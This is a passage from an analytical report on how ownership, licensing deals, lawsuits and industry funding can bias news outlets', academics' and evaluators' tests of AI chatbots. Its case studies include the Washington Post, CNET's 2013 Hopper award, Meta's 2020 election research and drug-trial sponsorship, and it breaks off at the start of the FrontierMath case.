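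Bezos has intervened more openly in the opinion pages. In 2024 he blocked an endorsement of Kamala Harris for president, and the next year he narrowed the section to the defence of personal liberties and free markets. Folkenflik (2025), in *'Washington Post' editorials omit a key disclosure*, found three editorials within two weeks that supported positions in line with Bezos's financial interests without mentioning them:

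- One defended Trump's demolition of the East Wing of the White House to build a ballroom. Amazon was a major donor to the project.
- Another praised the military's plans for small nuclear reactors, a year after Amazon had bought a stake in a company that develops them.
- The third urged Washington to speed up its approval of self-driving cars. Less than three weeks earlier, Amazon's self-driving company, Zoox, had named the city as its next market.

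The Post revised the ballroom editorial to mention Amazon's donation after Bill Grueskin, a former news executive who teaches at Columbia, asked about it, but didn't tell readers about the change. Folkenflik picked these editorials because they lacked a disclosure, so they can't show how often the Post leaves one out. He also notes that its reporters still routinely disclose Bezos's interests.

The Post's technology journalists run its chatbot tests. In June 2026 the newspaper used questions designed by university researchers to test whether AI models lean politically. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports that the model behind ChatGPT answered nearly every question with only left-leaning arguments. Wulfsohn (2026), in *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*, gives the share of such answers as 80%. Gemini gave both sides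 in more than 90% of its answers.

This was a bad result for OpenAI, which has had a licensing deal with the Post since April 2025. Schaul disclosed that partnership near the top. The article's opening doesn't mention Bezos or Amazon, although the test included Claude and Amazon has a stake in Claude's developer. Readers had at least as much reason to know about that stake, and any disclosure further down would have reached fewer of them. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) names six products from the test, none of them Amazon's. A model left out of a test can't score badly, but Amazon's models also have fewer users than most of those the Post chose.

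The Post's technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler has also run several contests between chatbots. In the reading contest, he gave five of them a novel, medical research, legal agreements and political speeches, then asked 115 questions. OODAloop quotes him as saying that the judges included the people who wrote the book and the scientific reports. Criminal Law Library Blog's *Which AI Really Gets It?* reports that Claude won. Claude also won a writing contest in which five authors who teach communication ranked apologies, a break-up text and other messages, according to Newman's *Claude Wins a Writing Contest*.

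Two wins for a product that Amazon has invested in could look suspicious. Outside experts judged both contests, which left the Post less room to favour anyone, though it still chose the tasks, the products and the judges. A fact-checking benchmark built by computer scientists in China and Britain, who don't share the Post's conflict, gives the results some support. Claude came first on it with 73% accuracy, according to *AI Just Isn't Right*. The Post has also ranked a product from Google, one of Amazon's main rivals, first. The Asia Business Daily's *The Most Accurate Free AI Revealed* reports that Google's AI Mode won in August 2025, when the Post and a group of librarians compared nine AI search tools.

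Bezos's interests are now so widespread that readers can infer little about bias from which product wins a test. A win for Claude helps Amazon's investment in Anthropic, and a win for ChatGPT helps OpenAI, which does business with both Amazon and the Post. Checking the choice of judges and questions is more useful.

An owner can also affect testing by cutting staff. In February 2026 the Post carried out a mass layoff, and Marcus (2026) blames Bezos for it in *How Jeff Bezos Brought Down the Washington Post*. Marcus isn't a neutral source, because she resigned from the paper in 2025 in a dispute over a column its publisher had killed. But contests with dozens of tasks and panels of experts take staff time, and a smaller newsroom can run fewer of them, whatever its owner thinks of the results.

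### How CBS overturned a CNET award

In 2013 the broadcaster CBS owned CNET, which reviews consumer technology and picked the official award winners at CES, the electronics industry's annual show in Las Vegas. That January, CNET's staff voted to give the top award to the Hopper with Sling, a television recorder from Dish Network that let viewers skip advertisements. CBS and other networks were suing Dish over the Hopper because advertisements paid for their programmes.

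CBS learned of the vote before CNET announced the winner. Mark Larkin, CNET's general manager, then told the staff the Hopper could not win and they had to vote again without it. According to The Verge, the rival technology site that broke the story, Larkin was in tears at one point and said he had fought the decision. Talking Points Memo (2013) relays The Verge's report that the order came from the office of CBS's chief executive, Leslie Moonves. The second vote went to the Razer Edge, a gaming tablet.

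CNET told readers that it had removed the Hopper from consideration because of the lawsuit, but not that it had already won. Lindsey Turrentine, who ran CNET's reviews, later confirmed the original vote. She wrote that she and her managers had fought through the night to honour the vote or at least explain what had happened (quoted in Techdirt's *CNET Finally Reports On Its Own Fight With CBS*, 2013). CBS told them to use the official statement and send all press questions to its communications department.

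The interference failed to keep attention off the Hopper and did CNET considerable harm. CNET reporter Greg Sandoval resigned, writing that he no longer believed CBS was committed to editorial independence (Poynter, *CNET reporter quits after reports that CBS impinged on editorial decision*, 2013). The show's organiser named the Hopper joint winner and dropped CNET as its awards partner. Rieder (2013), in *More Fallout from CBS' Heavy-Handed Meddling*, called the affair a "brutal blow" to the site's credibility.

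Few cases show an owner's influence on a product verdict so directly, because the same staff voted with and without the owner's instruction. The public learned of CBS's instruction partly by luck, because CNET had already named the Hopper as a finalist and people who knew about the vote talked to a competing news outlet. If CBS had kept the Hopper off the list of finalists, the omission would have looked like an ordinary editorial choice.

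CNET also announced that it would stop reviewing products that were the subject of a lawsuit with its parent company, CBS. Such a rule prevents slanted reviews of those products, but it leaves readers with no CNET review of them. It also favours CBS, because the products that lose coverage are the ones it is fighting in court.

### Whether a promised firewall is enough

An editorial firewall of the kind OpenAI offered TBPN is easy to provide and may do some good. But it is enough only if four conditions hold: the promise covers the decisions that matter, the owner would lose more than it gains by breaking it, outsiders can notice a breach, and coverage that the owner doesn't direct is free of the owner's influence.

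OpenAI's promise covers programming, guests and editorial decisions, which are the usual targets of interference, but Simo's message doesn't say who sets the hosts' pay, who can dismiss them or how long the show will have a budget. After the CNET affair, CBS promised CNET "100 percent editorial independence" in "covering actual news", according to an Associated Press report quoted in a reader's comment on Techdirt's article. That wording leaves out reviews and awards, where CBS had just intervened. A defender of firewalls can reasonably reply that owners should make broader promises.

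The claim about cost is stronger. An outlet that nobody believes is worth less to its owner, and Simo called editorial independence "foundational" to TBPN's credibility. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology, told NPR that an audience may take a show less seriously once it looks like a public relations vehicle. An article in Fortune (2026) defends technology companies that own media, noting that the public rarely objects when one media company buys another and arguing that an audience's trust makes any outlet valuable.

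But an owner who cares only about money will keep the promise only if the chance of exposure, multiplied by the resulting loss, is greater than the gain from interfering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that exposure would cost the owner $100 million. Interfering to get a kinder review worth $1 million is not worth the risk if the chance of exposure is above 1%. Interfering to help defeat a law that would cost the owner $150 million is worth it even if exposure is certain. A firewall should therefore protect routine reviews better than coverage that could make or save the owner a lot of money.

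TBPN is small compared with OpenAI's other interests. OpenAI had just raised money at an $852 billion valuation, so even a price of $300 million would be less than 0.04% of the company's value. A scandal could cost OpenAI more than it paid for the show, since people might also doubt the company's other promises.

Readers sometimes punish interference they can see. More than 300,000 digital subscribers cancelled the Post after Bezos blocked its Harris endorsement, and another 75,000 cancelled over later changes to the opinion pages. But the endorsement was a public tradition, so its absence was news. It took an experienced editor to notice the missing disclosure in the ballroom editorial, and a missing review or recall story is even harder to notice.

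The last claim is the weakest, because a firewall doesn't stop staff from guessing what the owner would like. Most of CNET's reviewers apparently didn't know about the lawsuit when they chose the Hopper. After the scandal all of them knew, and some readers predicted that they would avoid products CBS might dislike. There is no evidence that they did. OpenAI's promise has the same limit, because TBPN's hosts still know who pays them.

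Baron's account of Bezos is the best evidence for the other side because it describes an owner who left critical reporting alone. It also suggests that his restraint mattered more than any formal rule. When Bezos later wanted a different opinion section, he had the power to create one.

### What licensing deals pay

A licensing deal gives an AI company no control over the publisher's newsroom. OpenAI had signed deals with nearly twenty media groups by December 2025, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025). Some deals let the AI company train models on a publisher's articles. Others, such as the Post's agreement with OpenAI, cover only summaries, quotations and links in a chatbot's answers.

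Publishers rarely disclose how much AI companies pay them. News Corp's 2024 deal gave OpenAI access to current and archived articles from The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post and other titles. The Journal reported at the time that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, including credits for OpenAI's technology. Amazon reportedly pays The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year.

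Amazon's payments to the Times come to less than 1% of the publisher's 2024 revenue of about $2.6 billion, and News Corp's deal is worth about half a percent of its revenue. Newspapers that got only a small part of their income from mutual fund companies showed no sign of favouring them, which suggests that neither publisher has much reason to soften its coverage. But measuring the payments against revenue understates the pressure, because licensing articles that are already written costs almost nothing extra, so the payments make up a larger share of profit.

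Axios depends on an AI company more directly. Under a three-year deal signed in January 2025, OpenAI paid for it to open newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* notes that OpenAI had not funded newsrooms as part of a publisher deal before. OpenAI's money created the jobs of the journalists there, and they may worry about what happens when the deal ends. Axios has still asked awkward questions about OpenAI. In its report on the TBPN sale, it warned that the show could start to resemble a company's own marketing.

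The form of payment also affects the incentive. Neil Vogel, the chief executive of the magazine publisher People Inc., has described his company's OpenAI deal as "all you can eat" and Microsoft's as "a la carte". A publisher with a fixed fee earns the same whether the chatbot succeeds or fails, and has most reason to please the developer when the contract is up for renewal. Under Microsoft's scheme, a publisher earns more each time Microsoft's Copilot assistant uses its articles, so it gains directly when people use Copilot more, and a bad review could reduce its income.

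Opinions differ on what the AI companies are buying. The journalism scholar Jeff Jarvis has called the payments "pure lobbying", The Decoder reports. But developers also get articles they need and some protection from lawsuits. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism's *Journalism Zero* (2025) is based on 34 interviews, mostly with news executives and editors, whose views of the deals ranged from "a really scary moment for journalism" to "it could be free money".

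The deals could also blur the line between a publisher's business side and its journalism. *CEO's podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic* (Tani, 2026) reports friction at the magazine over a podcast about AI hosted by its chief executive, Nicholas Thompson. The Atlantic licenses its articles to OpenAI. An executive responsible for a publisher's income has an obvious conflict of interest when he interviews people from companies that might provide it.

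Researchers could test whether a deal changes coverage, because the dates of these deals are public. They would compare a newspaper's articles about its new partner with its articles about the partner's rivals, before and after the deal, and then make the same comparison at newspapers without a deal. The second comparison matters because an accident, for example, could make all coverage of OpenAI harsher. Even so, publishers that were already becoming friendlier to AI might be more likely to sign, so a change in their coverage might not be due to the deal. The Post reported a poor result for its partner in its political test, but that single case can't show what the paper would have written without the deal.

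### Publishers that sue the companies they review

A lawsuit gives a publisher an incentive to judge the defendant's products harshly. Publishers that have sued OpenAI and Microsoft include The New York Times, The Intercept, US News & World Report, several owned or managed by MediaNews Group, and Ziff Davis, which publishes technology reviews. One MediaNews suit, on behalf of nine regional publishers, seeks more than $10 billion. News Corp's companies have sued the AI search company Perplexity while taking money from OpenAI, so the group has opposite interests in two competing products.

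How a lawsuit might slant a news outlet's test of an AI product depends on what the lawsuit claims. The MediaNews publishers argue that chatbots take away their readers and advertising. A review that found ChatGPT's news summaries as good as the original articles would support that argument, and one that found them useless would weaken it. Other complaints concern false statements that a chatbot attributes to a newspaper, and a bad review would help those.

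Ziff Davis bought CNET in 2024 and sued OpenAI the following year, so CNET was again covering a company its owner was suing, as it had been in 2013. The rule CNET announced in 2013 would have required it to stop reviewing ChatGPT. Instead, it kept covering ChatGPT and added a note about the lawsuit to its articles. This was better for readers, because they could still read the coverage and take the conflict into account.

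### When news organisations test AI assistants

Even a publisher with no AI deal or lawsuit has an interest in how AI assistants perform. People who get their news from a chatbot may not visit the newspaper that reported it, and many publishers have lost visitors as Google has put AI-written summaries (AI Overviews) above its search results. A test that finds these products unreliable gives readers a reason to go back to the publisher.

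The Tow Center, a research institute at Columbia University's journalism school, tested eight AI search tools in 2025. Its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, Columbia Journalism Review reported, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles and expressed doubt only 15 times.

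Anyone can check whether a headline or link is correct, so there is little room for bias in the scoring. The choice of task is more open to criticism. Few people paste a paragraph into a chatbot to find out where it came from, and the researchers chose excerpts that Google's ordinary search handled well. The result shows that these tools were bad at crediting publishers, a major concern for publishers, but it doesn't show that they got 60% of everyday questions wrong. The tools also gave inaccurate citations for publishers that had licensing deals with their developers.

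The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, published a broader test, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

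Using many broadcasters made it less likely that one newsroom's quirks would decide the result, but the broadcasters all shared the same interest. The testers also asked the assistants to use the participating broadcasters' material where possible. Ordinary users rarely do this, and it created more chances for misattribution. Some criteria, such as whether an answer gave enough context, required judgement from journalists, whose own work includes providing context.

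Readers can also exaggerate a careful result. *AI Just Isn't Right* treats the 45% as how often chatbots are wrong and concludes that AI could be wrong "about half the time". The study's figure for major inaccuracy was less than half of that 45%.

The New York Times tested Google's AI Overviews with Oumi, a start-up that develops AI models. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports accuracy of 85% in the first round and 91% in the second. With that many searches, chance would move either figure by only about one percentage point, so the improvement is almost certainly not due to chance.

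Google objected that the questions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark whose answer key contains mistakes, and that they didn't resemble real searches. It also criticised Oumi's reliance on a single AI model, HallOumi. Google has an interest in rejecting the result, but these objections are reasonable. If 3% of the answers in the key were wrong and Google's summaries were right on those questions, the true accuracy in the second round would be 94%. Running more searches wouldn't remove that error.

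A publisher that competes with Google for readers judged Google using SimpleQA, a test made by a rival developer. Google has produced its own corrected version of SimpleQA, with 1,000 questions, and its Gemini 2.5 Pro model came first on it. Outsiders could help settle the matter by checking the disputed answers one by one, since most are plain facts with a source.

Descriptions of the result also varied more than the result did. An accuracy of 91% sounds respectable, but Slashdot's *Testing Suggests Google's AI Overviews Tells Millions of Lies Per Hour* quotes the technology site Ars Technica describing the same error rate as "hundreds of thousands of lies" every minute. Google answers so many searches that even rare mistakes add up, but "lies" suggests an intent to deceive, which the test didn't measure.

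For a more recent test, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots did "surprisingly well", while the AI summaries in some search engines needed more caution. Thirty questions are too few to rank similar products precisely. But an alarming result would probably have drawn more attention, so NPR's willingness to publish this one is some evidence of its honesty.

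Which?, a consumer organisation outside the news business, put 40 questions about money, law, health and travel to each of six AI tools and found inaccurate, unclear and risky advice. Which? sells consumer advice to subscribers, so it too competes with the products it tested.

| Test | Task | Main result | What the testers might gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tow Center, 2025 | Identify the article an excerpt came from | More than 60% of answers wrong | Support for journalism's complaints about missing credit |
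| European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025 | Answer questions about the news | Significant problems in 45% of answers, major inaccuracies in 20% | Readers and viewers who return to broadcasters |
| The New York Times and Oumi, 2025–26 | Answer short factual questions | 85% accurate, then 91% | Readers for the Times, publicity for Oumi's technology |
| NPR and NewsGuard, 2026 | Respond to foreign propaganda | Chatbots did well, some search summaries less so | Audience for NPR, demand for NewsGuard's ratings |
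| Which? | Give consumer advice | Inaccurate and risky advice | Subscribers for its own advice |

The tasks differ so much that these percentages can't be compared directly, and most of the products have changed since 2025. The tests that found serious faults are also weaker evidence together than the same number of independent tests would be, because nearly all the testers stood to gain from that conclusion. The same finding from a tester with no audience to protect would be stronger evidence. A publisher could also provide stronger evidence by repeating its own test on newer models with the original questions, because changing the questions each time lets it keep looking for a task on which the assistants still fail.

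## University researchers who depend on AI companies

University researchers don't compete with chatbots for readers, so they are well placed to check what newspapers and broadcasters report about AI products. Many also have secure jobs and the right to publish whatever they find. But AI research is expensive, and developers control much of the computing power and data it needs, so researchers may still need the goodwill of the company whose model they are testing.

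### What developers give, and what universities ask about

Developers fund particular projects through grants and laboratories through gifts, which usually have fewer conditions. They also pay for doctoral fellowships, let chosen researchers use private data, and give away computing credits. The Uhura tests of African languages received such credits from OpenAI. Some professors split their week between a university and a company, and many students work for a developer over the summer or hope to join one after graduating. An academic project can also become a business, as the chatbot ranking Arena did after starting at Berkeley.

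Universities differ in what they ask staff to disclose, but their rules mostly target money that a researcher receives personally:

| Support | Do university rules usually catch it? |
|---|---|
| Consulting fees, shares or a second job | Yes, the rules exist mainly for these |
| Research grant | Yes, because the university itself signs the agreement |
| Gift to a laboratory | Partly: the university records it, but the researcher may not have to list it as a conflict |
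| Computing credits or free use of a model | Often not, since no money changes hands |
| Access to private data | Partly: the university may sign a data agreement without treating it as a financial interest |
| A student's internship | Sometimes, but rarely as a conflict for the supervisor |
| Hope of a job | No |

Losing credits or data can end a project, just as losing a grant can, so these rules don't cover some of the most important ties in AI.

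Journals also ask researchers to disclose industry ties when they publish. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nature asks for ties from the past three years, PNAS from the past four and Science from the past five. A grant that ended four and a half years ago therefore counts as a competing interest at Science but not at Nature. All three journals rely on authors to report their own ties.

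### From tobacco money to technology money

In 1954 American tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with people who protected public health. They also set up a body to fund independent scientists. By 1986 it claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reports that most of this money went to research unrelated to the effects of smoking. Much of the science was good, but the people who chose the projects, often lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. They did fund research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

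Abdalla and Abdalla think technology companies' money could distort AI research much as tobacco companies' money distorted research. They don't claim that technology companies intend this, because nobody has documents from them comparable to those that exposed the tobacco industry's motives in lawsuits. They also concede that technology has done far more good than tobacco. But they point out that Google itself has treated funding as a reason to doubt research. It questioned a campaign group's critical research because Oracle, which stood to gain from harm to Google, had funded the group.

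To find out how common such funding was, they searched the published CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from one of 14 large technology companies at some point. The share among all 267 could be anywhere from 29%, if none of the other 118 had such funding, to 73%, if all of them did.

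Among those with known funding, 58% of professors who had published on AI ethics had received company grants, the same share as among AI researchers in general. This gives no sign that companies singled out ethicists for grants, though it is still awkward that so many people who judge the companies' conduct have taken their money. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs and student funding, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with known histories had a tie to the companies. That measure is very broad, since one internship decades ago is enough.

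More recently, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) counted papers instead of people. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies had funded 10% of those published between 2018 and 2022, while public and non-profit bodies had funded 51%. The companies' share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These are minimum figures because they come mainly from the papers' acknowledgements, and they end in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released.

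Bak-Coleman and colleagues looked for ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X in 295 papers from prominent journals. These companies include major AI developers, though the papers were about social media rather than AI. In 49% of the papers, at least one author had a tie to one of these companies recent enough for the journal to require disclosure. Only 20% of the papers revealed a tie anywhere in the text. Among the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had one.

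The figures of 10%, 49% and 52% differ largely because the first counts company money acknowledged in a paper, the second counts any author's recent tie, and the third counts funding at any time in a career. Bak-Coleman and colleagues' definition is broad in one respect, since it includes having written a paper with a company's employee. But their search missed a lot of funding. When they checked the CVs of journal editors, only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in the public records they had used for authors.

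Only 21% of authors had company ties, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. Papers with ties were unusually common in research on why people share false news and rare in research on how platforms work. This resembles the tobacco industry's preference for research on causes of cancer other than smoking. It could also mean that companies like to work with people who already study users' behaviour, and the researchers say they can't prove that funding changed what anyone studied.

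Some authors may not realise they have anything to declare. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes papers that acknowledged company funding but declared no competing interests. It speculates that researchers see such ties as irrelevant to their choices.

### How dependence can shape research without censorship

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who now leads the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, thinks universities depend on AI companies for more than grants. *The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) argues that recent progress in AI came mainly from data and computing power that a few companies own. Universities that want to take part need those resources, which gives the companies influence over what the public learns about AI.

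Companies can influence academic research without forbidding anything. In later posts, Whittaker writes that academics must either pay full price for access to the companies' systems or get it cheaply through a joint appointment or a job. Few can pay full price. A laboratory that depends on a developer's credits will naturally choose projects that the developer is happy to support, and its students will learn to find those projects interesting. Its researchers may never propose a study of working conditions among the people who label the developer's data.

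Companies do sometimes intervene directly. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" on sensitive topics, which could affect academics who write papers with them. But Whittaker's argument would hold even if companies never intervened. That also makes it hard to test, because a researcher would have to show which studies academics would have done with other resources. The skew in social media topics is what one would expect if she is right, but it is only a correlation.

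The usual reply is that refusing to work with companies would leave outsiders knowing even less. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that critical research is nearly impossible on systems that companies protect as trade secrets. Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, say much the same of social media, where researchers can't generate the key data themselves as they could for a food or a drug. Heiss and Freiling would still limit partnerships to topics without a conflict of interest, such as technical innovation, and use the law to open up access for other topics.

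In AI, the reply is strongest for work that needs a developer's training data, user conversations or unreleased models. It is weaker for ordinary product tests. Anyone can pay to question a public chatbot. Researchers can also download open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, and study their inner workings without asking permission. A university team that accepts a partnership to run a test it could have paid for itself takes on a conflict of interest for little benefit.

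### Meta and the 2020 election

The best-documented partnership of this kind began in August 2020, when Facebook (2020), now Meta, announced a joint study of how its platforms affected the American presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose 15 colleagues without the company's involvement. But Facebook already knew Stroud and Tucker, who chaired committees at Social Science One, an organisation that arranged access to the company's data.

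The academics and Meta's researchers planned a series of experiments. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The team paid a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks before the vote, and the others $25 to stay off for one week. The longer break reduced political activity, mostly online, but had almost no effect on polarisation or turnout. In other experiments the team put posts in date order, hid reshared posts or showed people less from sources that shared their politics.

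Control over the project was split:

| Part of the study | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Costs | Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money |
| Design | The academics, except that Meta could refuse on privacy or legal grounds and would not let them invent new features to test |
| Users' raw data | Meta only |
| Analysis | The academics made the decisions and checked the code, while Meta's staff worked with the raw data |
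| Interpretation and wording | The lead academic authors |
| Publication | Meta could review drafts to protect users' privacy, but could not block results |

The partners also registered their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance, which made it harder to hide an unwelcome result. An ethics board approved the experiments. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, watched the whole process as an independent observer. He sat in on about 350 online meetings and read emails, drafts and reviewers' comments.

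In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interview with Hendrix (2023), Wagner said that the partnership's studies were rigorous and trustworthy, and that the academics could not have done them without Meta. But he didn't want future projects to copy the arrangement, because it gave the academics "independence by permission", meaning that they had a great deal of freedom only because Meta had agreed to grant it.

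Meta's researchers turned down a team of academics who asked for data on who followed whom. After Science had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that Meta could have supplied network data after all, and that another team was using a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Outsiders can't ask precise questions about data they don't know exists, and former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer such questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

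Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers suggested starting with the feed experiments, which they expected to show the smallest effects. The first four papers produced headlines suggesting that Facebook hadn't caused America's divisions. There was also an innocent reason for this order, which the academics agreed to: the experiments were the quickest to analyse and the most likely to interest a leading journal. By May 2025 the project had published six papers out of 16 or more, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023, updated May 2025).

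The academics also could not control what Meta said about their work. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the papers added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms alone caused harmful polarisation. The journal Science objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal. The academics had, however, persuaded Meta not to release the statement before the papers. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) also says that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". Wagner's account supports much of this claim, but not that their independence was full.

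A more serious problem emerged in 2024. One experiment had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in Facebook's usual feed, which an algorithm sorts, than in a feed in date order. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The paper on the experiment hadn't reported these changes. Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of untrustworthy news in users' feeds fell by about 24% during this period.

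The algorithmic feed had about 59 units of untrustworthy content for every 100 in the date-ordered feed, a gap of 41%. If the emergency changes lowered the algorithmic feed's number by 24% throughout the experiment, it would normally have been about 78, a gap of 22%. This estimate is rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently and covered slightly different dates, so the true correction could be smaller or larger. Registration couldn't prevent the problem because it bound only the researchers to a plan, and Meta could still change its product.

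### What drug research shows about sponsors

None of this shows how often a company's support changes a study's conclusion. Medicine has much better evidence, because companies have paid for thousands of trials of their own products and other funders have paid for similar ones. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared the two groups. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, published the review.

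Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported that the product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions matched their results less often. The evidence on harmful side effects was too weak to support a conclusion.

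Lundh and colleagues found that poor methods didn't explain the gap. Researchers in sponsored studies assigned patients randomly and kept track of them about as well as those in other studies, and they were better at blinding, which means hiding who received which treatment. A reader using a standard quality checklist would have found no reason to trust the sponsored trials less.

Companies may choose to sponsor trials of their better drugs, which could innocently explain part of the gap. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different funders. The antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, but in only one of three with other funding. Across all the drugs studied, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial.

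Most of this effect arose because some trials went unpublished. When Oostrom added those trials to her data, much of the sponsors' advantage disappeared. The advantage was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials before starting them. Other things also changed in those years, but *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) gives another reason to think registration helps. It reports a suspicious jump in the number of results just past the usual threshold for statistical significance among trials that weren't registered in advance.

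### How much of this applies to AI

Unpublished results are a danger in AI research too, because a laboratory with a developer's grant could quietly withhold results that embarrass the developer. The Cochrane finding on quality is also relevant, since an AI test can use thousands of questions, score them correctly and publish its code, but still cover only the tasks on which the sponsor's model does well.

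The damage would be harder to measure in AI. Oostrom could include unpublished trials because earlier researchers had found them in public registers, company files and the records of the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator. AI testing has no register that covers most studies and no regulator that routinely collects their results, so an abandoned test may leave no trace. AI laboratories could register their studies without waiting for a law, but medicine's experience suggests that many would do so only if journals and conferences required it.

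AI tests are much easier to repeat than drug trials. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, while another university can often repeat a test of a public chatbot within days if the product hasn't changed. But a developer can alter a chatbot overnight without telling anyone, as Meta altered its feed, whereas a drug contains the same molecule in every trial. Testers therefore need to record which version they used and, where possible, get the developer to keep it available.

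The size of the effect in drug trials doesn't carry over to AI research, because a drug company pays for a trial to find out whether its own product works, whereas many grants to AI researchers support general work that doesn't involve evaluating a product. A closer estimate would require comparing results from researchers with and without company ties who tested the same models on the same kinds of task. None of the counts of AI funding includes that comparison.

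### What tenure, peer review and the right to publish protect

Tenure makes it hard for a university to dismiss a professor over an unwelcome finding. It doesn't guarantee the professor any computing power, and it does nothing for doctoral students who want jobs in industry. Younger academics don't have tenure yet, and Wagner noted that one of the Meta project's slower papers had a lead author who needed the publication for a tenure application. Companies can also put pressure on the university. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that Imperial Tobacco stopped funding a conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

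Peer review can catch faulty statistics and claims that go beyond the evidence. But reviewers mostly see what the authors send them, and those who approved the Facebook feed paper would have found nothing in it about the 63 emergency changes. Reviewers may also have conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found recent company ties among 30% of the 82 reviewers whose names the journals published, and academic editors with such ties handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor. None of the published papers mentioned these ties. Medicine had peer review throughout the years of tobacco funding, and public health researchers didn't treat it as a solution.

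A contractual right to publish stops a company from burying a finished study. It doesn't oblige the company to help with the next one, and it may not protect a researcher who is sued over how they obtained their data. It also covers only what the researcher was able to learn. Meta couldn't stop the academics from publishing any of their results, but they had to write their paper without the network data they had requested.

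## Evaluators paid or owned by the companies they test

Evaluation organisations can depend on developers more directly than universities do, because the developer may be their customer. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary study from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders, and counted how often outsiders did the work.

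Developers did 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Outsiders did the other 166 or so, and the same few organisations appeared repeatedly in different developers' cards. Some took money from the developers they were helping to assess. The funding came from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was more concentrated than chance would explain.

The study doesn't show whether the money changed any result. It also relies on system cards, which developers write, so it misses any outside test that a developer left out. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers can boost some findings by choosing what to feature in those cards. A simple count gives a quick run of a public question set the same weight as weeks of specialist work. The researchers acknowledge that they could map only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose. In the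 best-known case, the evaluator kept the developer's name secret until the developer had a good score to announce.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of new problems written by mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that models couldn't learn the answers in training.

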